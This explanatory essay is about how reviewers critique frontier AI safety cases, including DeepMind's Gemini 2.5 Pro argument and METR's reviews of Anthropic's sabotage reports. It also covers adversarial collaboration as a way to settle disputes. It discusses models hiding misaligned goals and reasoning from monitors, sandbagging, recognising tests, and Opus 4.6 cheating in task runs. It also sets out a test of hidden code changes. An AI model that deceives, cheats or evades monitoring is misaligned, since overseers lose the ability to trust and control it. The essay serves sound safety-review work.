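The reviewers focused on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They found no threat modelling or worked examples to support it, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They then looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both accidents, ordinary controls let through a single harmful change that nobody had tried to hide.

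These examples are weaker than they first appear. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage passes that threshold, but DeepMind could deny that it significantly harmed humanity. The reviewers also mention the bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 through a trader's unauthorised positions. That case is closer to deliberate sabotage, but because the trader concealed what he was doing, it mainly raises doubts about how much stealth is necessary.

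The reviewers' undercutting defeaters are stronger because they don't depend on a definition of severe harm. Even if ordinary oversight always restrained people, it might not restrain an AI that works faster than its supervisors can react, has more opportunities to cause harm or writes more code than anyone can check. To save money, a company might also supervise an AI less closely than it supervises its staff. DeepMind had listed these possibilities without resolving them.

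Another defeater concerns the software around the model, because DeepMind mostly tested the model alone. The software's instructions to the model may include where it is running and what it can reach, which would give it some of the situational awareness it lacks. Software that lets the model take many steps may also let it combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence, which reduces its need for stealth.

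The reviewers advised DeepMind to claim that the model lacks both abilities, rather than that it lacks at least one, because a model with only one might still do severe harm. That would make the branch about the model's abilities harder to support but the other branch easier, since DeepMind would have to show only that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities. The change would not help against examples like the CrowdStrike outage, which required neither ability.

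### How strongly the tests supported each claim

The reviewers judged a likelihood ratio for each claim about the tests, as Ana and Ben did for M's trials, but expressed it in words because they thought any figures would be too subjective and because several tests overlapped. Their scale ran from strong, moderate and weak confirmation, through mixed or neutral, to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
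|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires. | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests. | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests. | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak |

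In their ratings, the reviewers largely accepted the test results and objected mainly to what DeepMind inferred from them. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automatic filter. Two others were weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

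The two team members who did this rating said it made them examine the evidence from new angles, but they did not find the ratings themselves directly useful. The team recommends the exercise only if there is time.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases against the claims that the argument depended on most. None is meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm. DeepMind could accept all three and still believe the model was safe, but it would need a new argument for its safety.

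The counter-case about testing contains six objections, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. The first three are that the model may have sandbagged, that the awareness tests were too narrow, and that the stealth tests overlapped. The fourth is that tests of behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. The fifth is that DeepMind gave no argument that such tests are enough by themselves. The sixth is that engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known testing method can establish this without examining the system's inner workings.

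DeepMind could answer some of these objections by running a wider range of tests, but no amount of testing would meet the one-in-a-billion standard. That dispute is about how much assurance an AI developer must provide, and more evidence about Gemini would not settle it.

The counter-case about oversight combines the defeaters already described with human reviewers' alert fatigue and their tendency to trust automated systems too much. It also includes a circular dependence. If AI models help write the software that monitors later models, they may put weaknesses in it.

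The remaining counter-case is that model tests are not enough without evidence about the company running the model. The reviewers wanted to know how DeepMind controls updates, protects its testing software from the models under test, handles commercial pressure and ensures its safety staff are competent. Other safety-critical industries ask for such evidence, but the objection would apply to almost any AI safety case that rests on model tests alone.

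Because the reviewers had so little contact with DeepMind, they spent effort filling gaps themselves, drawing up their own list of routes to harm and an eleven-component model of the deployed system. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material.

### A table of defeaters with status and severity

In August 2026 two members of the review team and four others published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which reuses DeepMind's argument in a larger safety case. In their scenario, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write its product code. RobotCorp starts from DeepMind's argument that the model is unable to scheme, then adds controls in case it can. A table lists 18 defeaters with their targets, status and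 severity. Seven of them are:

| Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that oversight of people and of AI is equivalent | It lacked evidence, and AIs differ from people in speed and volume of output. | Superseded | Low, because stricter controls replace it |
| Claim that an agent under oversight needs top human-level stealth to cause harm | The agent may act faster than overseers can respond. | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
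| Side-claim that four properties of the controls are jointly sufficient | One fault could affect all four. | Open, acknowledged | High |
| Claim that a misaligned model would need basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | The term "basic situational awareness" is too vague to show what would satisfy or defeat the claim. | Open | Moderate |
| Claims based on the stealth and awareness tests | A model that recognised the tests could change its behaviour. | Open | High for the inability argument, inapplicable to the controls |
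| Top-level claim, with a target of 1 in 10,000 | RobotCorp has not derived the figure. | Open | Moderate |
| Side-claim that RobotCorp has identified all residual risks | Using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. | Open | High, and more evidence cannot resolve it |

The severity of a defeater depends on the rest of the safety case. Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for the argument that the model cannot scheme, because that argument relies on tests of the model. It does not affect the controls, which are supposed to work even if the model can scheme. As RobotCorp relies more on the controls, many of the inherited defeaters matter less.

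Seventeen of the 18 defeaters remain open. An open defeater shows where RobotCorp needs more evidence or a better argument, but it does not mean that the safety case will fail. In the scenario, RobotCorp is only deciding whether to keep investing in the project, so it can proceed with open defeaters that would be unacceptable if it were deciding whether to let the agent write code for real robots.

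The table does not define "high" or "moderate", and a reader would struggle to tell "acknowledged, unresolved" from "open, acknowledged". It also has no column for who must act on each defeater or by when.

### METR's ratings of Anthropic's claims

METR developed a different format when reviewing Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. In the first report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4 and examined nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

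In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), tables rate each claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. The ratings for the overall conclusion and the three general claims were:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk. | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
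| Claim 1: Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks. | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Claim 3: It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across interactions. | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR rated rigour and agreement separately instead of giving a single verdict, so it could say that a claim was probably true but that Anthropic had argued for it badly.

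METR also gave each objection a severity label. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects it.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic revised its report between the two versions and addressed many of METR's objections. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped. The counts don't show how each one was resolved. A developer can remove an objection by providing better evidence, explaining something more clearly or claiming less.

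### The dispute over Claim 2

METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Opus 4 writes out much of its reasoning before it answers, and people or other models can read this text for signs of misaligned goals. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had a hidden motive, it would have to work out how to conceal it without writing down any of that reasoning, in every setting where Anthropic was watching. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

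METR accepted that Opus 4 probably could not conceal a complex plan, but replied that keeping quiet about a goal may not take a plan. It could come naturally to the model, or training could have taught it, which would be more likely if Anthropic had penalised reasoning that looked misaligned. In reply to a checklist of assumptions, Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

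This objection is an undercutting defeater because METR argued that the evidence about complex tasks did not cover simple ones, without claiming that Opus 4 had hidden goals. METR said the objection slightly lowered its confidence in the overall conclusion, but that experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities still made significant sabotage unlikely.

The doubt also applied to Claim 3, which relied heavily on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. If Opus 4 could detect a test without writing this down, Anthropic might see good behaviour that would not continue outside the test. METR recorded this as a separate significant issue.

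Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) responded for Anthropic in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, largely agreeing with METR's review and with another by a separate team inside the company. They said the review process led to substantial changes in their account of how sabotage might happen, and to changes in training meant to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor. They did not endorse every concern, and their announcement does not identify the ones they rejected. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some disagreements. METR had attached each objection to a claim, and if Anthropic had replied in the same form, readers could have seen which disputes remained.

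### Evaluation awareness in later reviews

By early 2026, evaluation awareness had become METR's main objection. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and a new set of four general claims. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on one of them, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment.

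Anthropic had argued that generating fresh test scenarios for each run reduced the risk of misleading results. METR still expected models to recognise these scenarios as artificial, and said it could learn little from the results unless Anthropic also measured how often models did so and how it changed their behaviour. METR also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods of looking for cheating differed between the two models.

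METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's revised report in a second document. Significant issues fell from eight to six and minor issues from 15 to nine. METR moved from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training practices were unlikely to produce dangerous goals. All three significant issues with the claim about hiding goals remained. Several of the issues that disappeared were requests to explain a step or state a claim more exactly, which Anthropic could meet by rewriting. Anthropic would have had to run new experiments to resolve the doubt about evaluation awareness.

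The doubt has since grown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and acting on that belief. It found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, although METR had asked it in March to investigate this.

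### Separating an objection that matters from a quibble

METR's labels help a board of directors tell which objections should stop a release, because each label rates an objection by how much it affects the report's conclusion. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its safety training as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was barely evidence at all, but it called the issue minor because Anthropic had better evidence for the same claim.

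A reviewer can make that judgement only if they know how much each item of evidence contributes. METR complained that Anthropic gave three reasons for believing Claim 2 without saying which mattered most. If the claim needs all three, refuting one leaves it unsupported, but if any one is enough, the claim still stands. METR asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it had come out differently or turned out to be wrong. A developer who does this in advance can't later dismiss a successful criticism by saying the evidence was never important.

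Labels on individual issues can miss their combined effect. METR addressed this in its review of the Opus 4.6 report by recording, as a separate significant issue, that the evidence as a whole did not strongly support the claim about hiding goals.

A larger weakness in METR's definition of "critical" is that an argument could fail completely without producing a critical issue, as long as METR had other reasons to believe the conclusion. An issue is critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident that Opus 4.6's sabotage risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR found the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion but labelled its objections only "significant".

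A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the safety argument justifies the release, because it doesn't yet have weeks of public use as evidence. Reviewers could give each issue two labels, one for its effect on the developer's argument and one for its effect on their own view of the risk.

Reviewers should also assess each conclusion separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An objection about the threshold could be minor for the first conclusion and critical for the second.

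### The two formats compared

| | Review of DeepMind's safety case | METR's sabotage reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Where an objection attaches | A numbered element of the argument | A claim, often with the disputed passage quoted |
| Severity | No label on individual defeaters | Minor, significant or critical |
| View of the conclusion | The safety case does not justify it | Agrees, with reservations about some claims |
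| Contact with the developer | A clarification beforehand and a chance to comment on a draft | Several rounds of questions, private evidence and revised reports |

The DeepMind reviewers located their objections more precisely, because they could point to a single inference. METR's tables list objections only by whole claim, with the details in the text below. METR's format is better for a decision-maker, who can quickly see which claims are in doubt and how much that matters.

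Contact with the developer accounts for much of the difference in results. METR could ask Anthropic for missing facts and withdraw an objection once it had them. In its review of the February 2026 report, it marked several issues as "resolved by private correspondence". This spares readers some objections that only reflected missing information, but they have to take METR's word that the private answers were good enough. Access also varies between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight.

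Neither format makes it easy to follow an objection from one report to the next. Anthropic's 2025 report covered what a model can hide under Claim 2, its February 2026 report covered it under Claims 3 and 4, and its August 2026 report made "strong covert capabilities" the subject of Claim 1. A reader tracing METR's original objection has to match these claims by hand. If the objection had a permanent number, as a software bug does, Anthropic could list it in each new report with its status and the evidence that had changed since the previous report.

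## Agreeing with an opponent on what would settle the matter

A recorded objection can stay open through several rounds of review if the two sides never agree on what evidence would resolve it. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree on this before anyone collects data by designing a test together, writing down what each side expects and how they would interpret other outcomes, and deciding how to report the results.

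### Two psychologists and a bank teller

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used the method on a dispute about human judgement. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a very bright, outspoken 31-year-old who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

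Daniel Kahneman thought people made this mistake because Linda resembles a typical feminist more than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused it, at least when the question asked for numbers of people. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does. He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which can only mean people who are both, and predicted the mistake would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase as a fair test but predicted the mistake would remain. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

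Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different groups saw different descriptions. In the first experiment, each participant also made an estimate for an unrelated category, high school teachers. Each side could then propose one more experiment. Hertwig's left out the unrelated category, and Kahneman's used five unrelated categories.

| Average estimate per 100 people | First experiment | Hertwig's experiment | Kahneman's experiment |
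|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With Hertwig's wording, the mistake appeared in the first and third experiments but not in the second. None of the three had expected the second result, and Kahneman called it a complete surprise. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the stereotype. They still disagreed about the explanation, and each wrote a closing statement for the joint paper.

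Mellers and colleagues did not consider this a failure, because they judged a collaboration by whether it produced surprising results and testable ideas. Theirs left a question clear enough for others to investigate. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues that found the mistake again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. The database still classes the outcome as mixed because a story about another character, James, produced no effect.

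The paper also offers a protocol for other opponents to follow, and several of its rules guard against bad behaviour. The arbiter records the predictions so that nobody can misremember them. The participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Everyone works to deadlines, because delay "is likely to breed discord". An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar earlier, although Mellers and colleagues had presented the method as new.

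### Looking for a crux

An agreed test is worth running only if it addresses a crux, which is a question whose answer would move at least one side substantially towards the other. To find one, each side can say what evidence would change its mind, and the other can say whether it would accept the same evidence.

People often name events that would change their minds but that they are sure will never happen. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, call events of this kind "red flags" if they would raise a person's estimate of the risk. They rank possible cruxes by how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If C is the event in question, then

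value of information = P(C) × D(yes) + P(not C) × D(no).

Each D measures how far that answer would move the person's probability of the outcome they ultimately care about. If the probability is p before the answer and q after it, then

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In one of the report's examples, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that a particular warning sign will appear. Her estimate will rise to 28 per cent if it does and fall to 15.7 per cent if it does not. She would learn only about 2 per cent as much from finding out whether the sign appears as from finding out whether the catastrophe will happen.

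Before paying for a test, a company and its critic can each estimate how likely each result is. If both are nearly certain of the same result, the money is better spent elsewhere, even if the other result would be dramatic.

### Joint statements by opposing experts

Two experts sometimes do not know exactly what they disagree about, and English civil courts have a procedure for finding out. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a judge may order opposing experts to discuss the technical issues and agree where they can. The judge may then order them to write a joint statement listing the issues on which they agree and disagree, with a summary of their reasons for disagreeing.

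Nobody may refer to the content of the experts' discussion at trial unless the parties consent, so an expert can concede a point without the other side quoting it there. An agreement between the experts binds the parties only if they expressly accept it.

A joint statement needs no new data and could take days, while an experiment takes months. It also records where both sides think they disagree, whereas a reviewer's list of objections gives only the reviewer's view. But the experts can describe a disagreement perfectly and still have no way to resolve it. For an AI safety case, a joint statement would be a sensible first step because it shows which disputes are worth testing.

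### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration tested two explanations of how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience (summarised on the blog Ethical Psychology, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness occurs when the brain broadcasts information widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, consciousness corresponds to the integration of information, especially in the posterior cortex, at the back.

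*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, *Nature*, 2025) reports an experiment that leading advocates of both theories helped to design. These advocates, who also co-authored the paper, worked with researchers committed to neither theory. Together they registered in advance the design, the conflicting predictions and what each outcome would mean for the theories. The 256 participants looked at images, such as faces and objects, that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. The researchers measured their brain activity with three neuroimaging techniques, including electrodes inside the skulls of some patients.

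| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person is seeing? | The posterior cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | They could read the type of image in both, but the prefrontal cortex held little about some other features. |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A short burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back tracked the duration. The second burst was generally missing at the front. |
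| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the posterior cortex, for as long as the image is visible | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | The sustained synchronisation was missing. There was some between frontal and early visual areas. |

Each theory therefore failed at least one prediction that its own advocates had approved, but no advocate abandoned their theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the results from the posterior cortex, while supporters of workspace theory emphasised what the researchers could read from the prefrontal cortex. Both sides explained their failures by pointing to the limits of the experiment.

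Scientists can reasonably keep a theory after one failed prediction, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about how to measure brain activity. But these assumptions can weaken an agreed test from the start. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, warns that opponents who want a test on which every theory makes a prediction may settle for something peripheral to the theories. Some may also have little confidence in their predictions. A developer and a critic could make the same mistake by choosing a test that is easy to agree on but has little bearing on the safety case.

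Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely adopt their opponent's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent said that neither had, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's view holds.

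### Forecasters and AI researchers on catastrophe

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the concerned group through a wider search and recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

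*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier tournament run by the same institute, neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months, although they had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two groups had not engaged with each other enough. In the new study, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks and the median concerned participant spent 31. Pairs of opponents met on video calls every two weeks, summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

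The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even the second change had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent ten minutes on each forecast for 33 of the most promising, and about an hour on each of four questions. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each answer would be expected to narrow or widen the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant.

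| Will this happen by 2030? | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median | Expected effect on the gap for the median pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. | 25% | 1% | Narrows it by 5.35% |
| The computing power needed for the best performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month. | 15% | 2% | Narrows it by 1.43% |
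| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4 per cent a year from 2023. | 25% | 10% | Narrows it by 0.09% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. | 10% | 20% | Widens it by 1.64% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates of the risk. | 20% | 3% | Widens it by 10.33% |

The question about METR was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, counting two versions of it. In the report's example pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to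 about 19 points.

Averaging the pair's views gives a 22 per cent chance that METR finds the abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, while weighting their published figures directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best available crux is expected to reduce the 22.7-point disagreement by about one point, and only because Yael would be reassured if METR did not find them.

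### What has happened to the questions since

Most of the short-term questions, including the one about METR, run until 2030 unless the event happens sooner. Some of the answers would do little to settle the disagreement. The mathematics question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide whether AI was responsible. Both groups thought this unlikely, though the sceptics thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did.

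The median concerned participant expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if AI solved one of the problems and 23.75 per cent if it did not. The sceptics' figures were 0.12 and 0.10 per cent. By these forecasts, the gap between the groups would stay about as wide even if AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

In *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk*, the institute also scored forecasts on 38 questions from the earlier tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These results do not favour either group's view of the longer term.

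### Why understanding did not bring agreement

The participants could state their opponents' case. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, the sceptics' summaries of the concerned group's arguments largely matched what that group had written, and vice versa. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 200-fold difference in the estimates, although matching summaries don't prove deep understanding and some participants complained that the other side had misread them.

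The groups also agreed on some predictions that outsiders might have expected to divide them. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work. For a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. They differed greatly on when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

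The two groups also had different underlying habits of reasoning. The sceptics started from the view that extinction requires a long chain of events to all go wrong, while members of the concerned group started from the view that survival requires a chain of events to all go right. Reviewers of Carlsmith's six premises had the same dispute, and no observation before 2030 would show which starting point is right. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which suggests that they trusted their own side's way of judging evidence more than any particular piece of evidence.

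*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. An experiment can settle a factual premise and sometimes a causal one. It does little to settle definitional or moral premises, and even a difference in definition can account for much of a disagreement. For example, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gave probabilities similar to those of the study's concerned group, except that they thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

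The study is limited evidence because it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and better cruxes may exist. People's forecasts of how they would react to an event are also unreliable. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two increasingly deadly or costly disasters, their median estimate of the risk of a later catastrophe, if those disasters happened, was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on it, the estimate was 17 per cent.

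### Whether a safety case is easier to agree about

A developer could reply that a safety case is much narrower, since it covers one model in one setting for perhaps six months. The two sides can run a test this month instead of waiting until 2030. They only have to agree on whether a particular result would justify a particular decision, not on the fate of humanity. Someone who thinks AI will probably end in disaster can still accept that M failed a fair test.

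This reply is good for claims low in the argument. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how people think, but they could agree on a phrase to test and on what each expected. The reply is weaker near the top, because a claim that a model contributes very little to catastrophic risk depends on the same broad expectations that divided the forecasters. Those expectations can also affect lower claims, since a reviewer who expects AI systems to deceive people will think a misleading test result more likely. Unlike the psychologists, a company also has a release date and a commercial interest in the outcome.

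The two sides should therefore look for the highest claim in the argument that they can still test. If a claim is too broad, no result will settle it, and if it is too narrow, the critic can lose the test and reasonably keep the objection.

### An agreed test of hidden reasoning

Suppose M writes out its reasoning before it acts, and the company's monitoring software reads this text. The company adds to its safety case the claim that M cannot make an unapproved change to software without revealing it in the written reasoning. A critic thinks M can, much as METR doubted a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.

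The company and the reviewer begin with a joint statement. They agree that M could silently alter one line, which takes almost no reasoning, but could not silently plan a week's work. They disagree about whether it could silently make changes that would take an engineer about an hour. The company narrows its claim to changes of that size or larger and says that another safeguard has to cover smaller ones. The remaining disagreement is narrow enough to test. It still matters because an hour's work is enough to build a way around the company's approval process.

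They choose an outside engineer as arbiter and agree on this test:

- **Task:** M receives 100 ordinary coding jobs. In each, the testers also tell it to add a particular harmless change, of about an hour's work, and to keep it out of the written reasoning.
- **Detection:** The monitoring software and two people read the reasoning from these jobs, mixed with 100 jobs that have no hidden change. They may wrongly flag no more than five of the second group, so they can't succeed by flagging everything.
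- **Success for M:** The extra change works and nobody flags it.
- **Check on effort:** M also gets 20 one-line changes that it has already made correctly with its written reasoning switched off. It should be able to hide most of these.

The company expects M to succeed in about 1 of 100 attempts, and the critic expects about 20. Before the test, they both sign a table that lists what will follow from each possible result.

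| Result | What the company will do | What the critic will do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 successes | Keep the claim for this version of M | Withdraw the objection for this version of M |
| 3 to 9 successes | Propose one further experiment within two weeks, and leave the claim marked as disputed | The same |
| 10 or more successes | Remove the claim, and not rely on reading M's reasoning to catch such changes | State which other safeguard would answer the objection |
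| Fewer than 15 of the 20 one-line changes hidden | Treat the main result as void and let outside specialists improve the prompts | The same |

The test distinguishes the two predictions well. If M's true success rate is 1 per cent, there is a 92 per cent chance of two successes or fewer. If it is 20 per cent, ten or more are almost certain. A true rate of 5 per cent would probably give between three and nine, which is why the agreement provides for further experiments. The arbiter selects the jobs, keeps the records and publishes all the counts within six weeks, with a short statement from each side. If either side withdraws, the arbiter still publishes the counts and reports the withdrawal.

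The two sides can also check in advance whether the test is a good crux. Suppose the company puts the chance that M can hide such changes at the rate the critic expects at 3 per cent, and the critic puts it at 40 per cent. Both accept that if M has the ability, there is a one-in-four chance that it would underperform in the main test and still pass the check on effort. Two successes or fewer would lower the critic's estimate to about 15 per cent and the company's to just under 1 per cent, closing about 60 per cent of the gap. Ten or more would convince both that M has the ability. These figures are invented, but they show what the two sides gain by agreeing beforehand on how to read a result.

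If the critic instead thought a capable M had a 90 per cent chance of underperforming undetected, two successes or fewer would leave the critic at 39 per cent, almost exactly where they began. The crux would then be whether the company can tell when M is underperforming, so the two sides should design a test of that first.

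## Flaws that a reviewer cannot point to

A reviewer can be right to reject a safety case without being able to name the faulty claim. This can happen when small doubts are spread over many premises, when the argument is too long to search, when nobody listed one of the hazards, when a single doubt weakens many tests at once, or when the two sides disagree about what the system is and which harms count.

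### Finding the first disputed step

Suppose the company calculates from a log of 1,024 events how long the monitoring software was off during M's trials. It gets zero minutes, and a reviewer using the same log gets seven. Both kept a running total, so they compare their totals after event 512. If the totals match, they diverged in the second half of the log; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The two sides then compare totals at the middle of that half, and so on. After ten comparisons, one event is left, with matching totals before it and different totals after it. Anyone can look up that event and see who misread it.

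Computer scientists call this bisection. Because each round halves the search, a log of a million events would need only 20 rounds.

Bisection works only if both sides have their own answer at every midpoint, agree on the order of the steps, and have a judge who can check a single step. If the two sides' totals could differ, match again by coincidence, and then differ once more, bisection would still find a step where they diverge, but it might not be the first.

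A dispute over a less orderly argument can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. Because the reviewer knew where to look, the dispute has narrowed to the version, which a human judge can quickly check without understanding the rest of the program.

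### Obfuscated arguments

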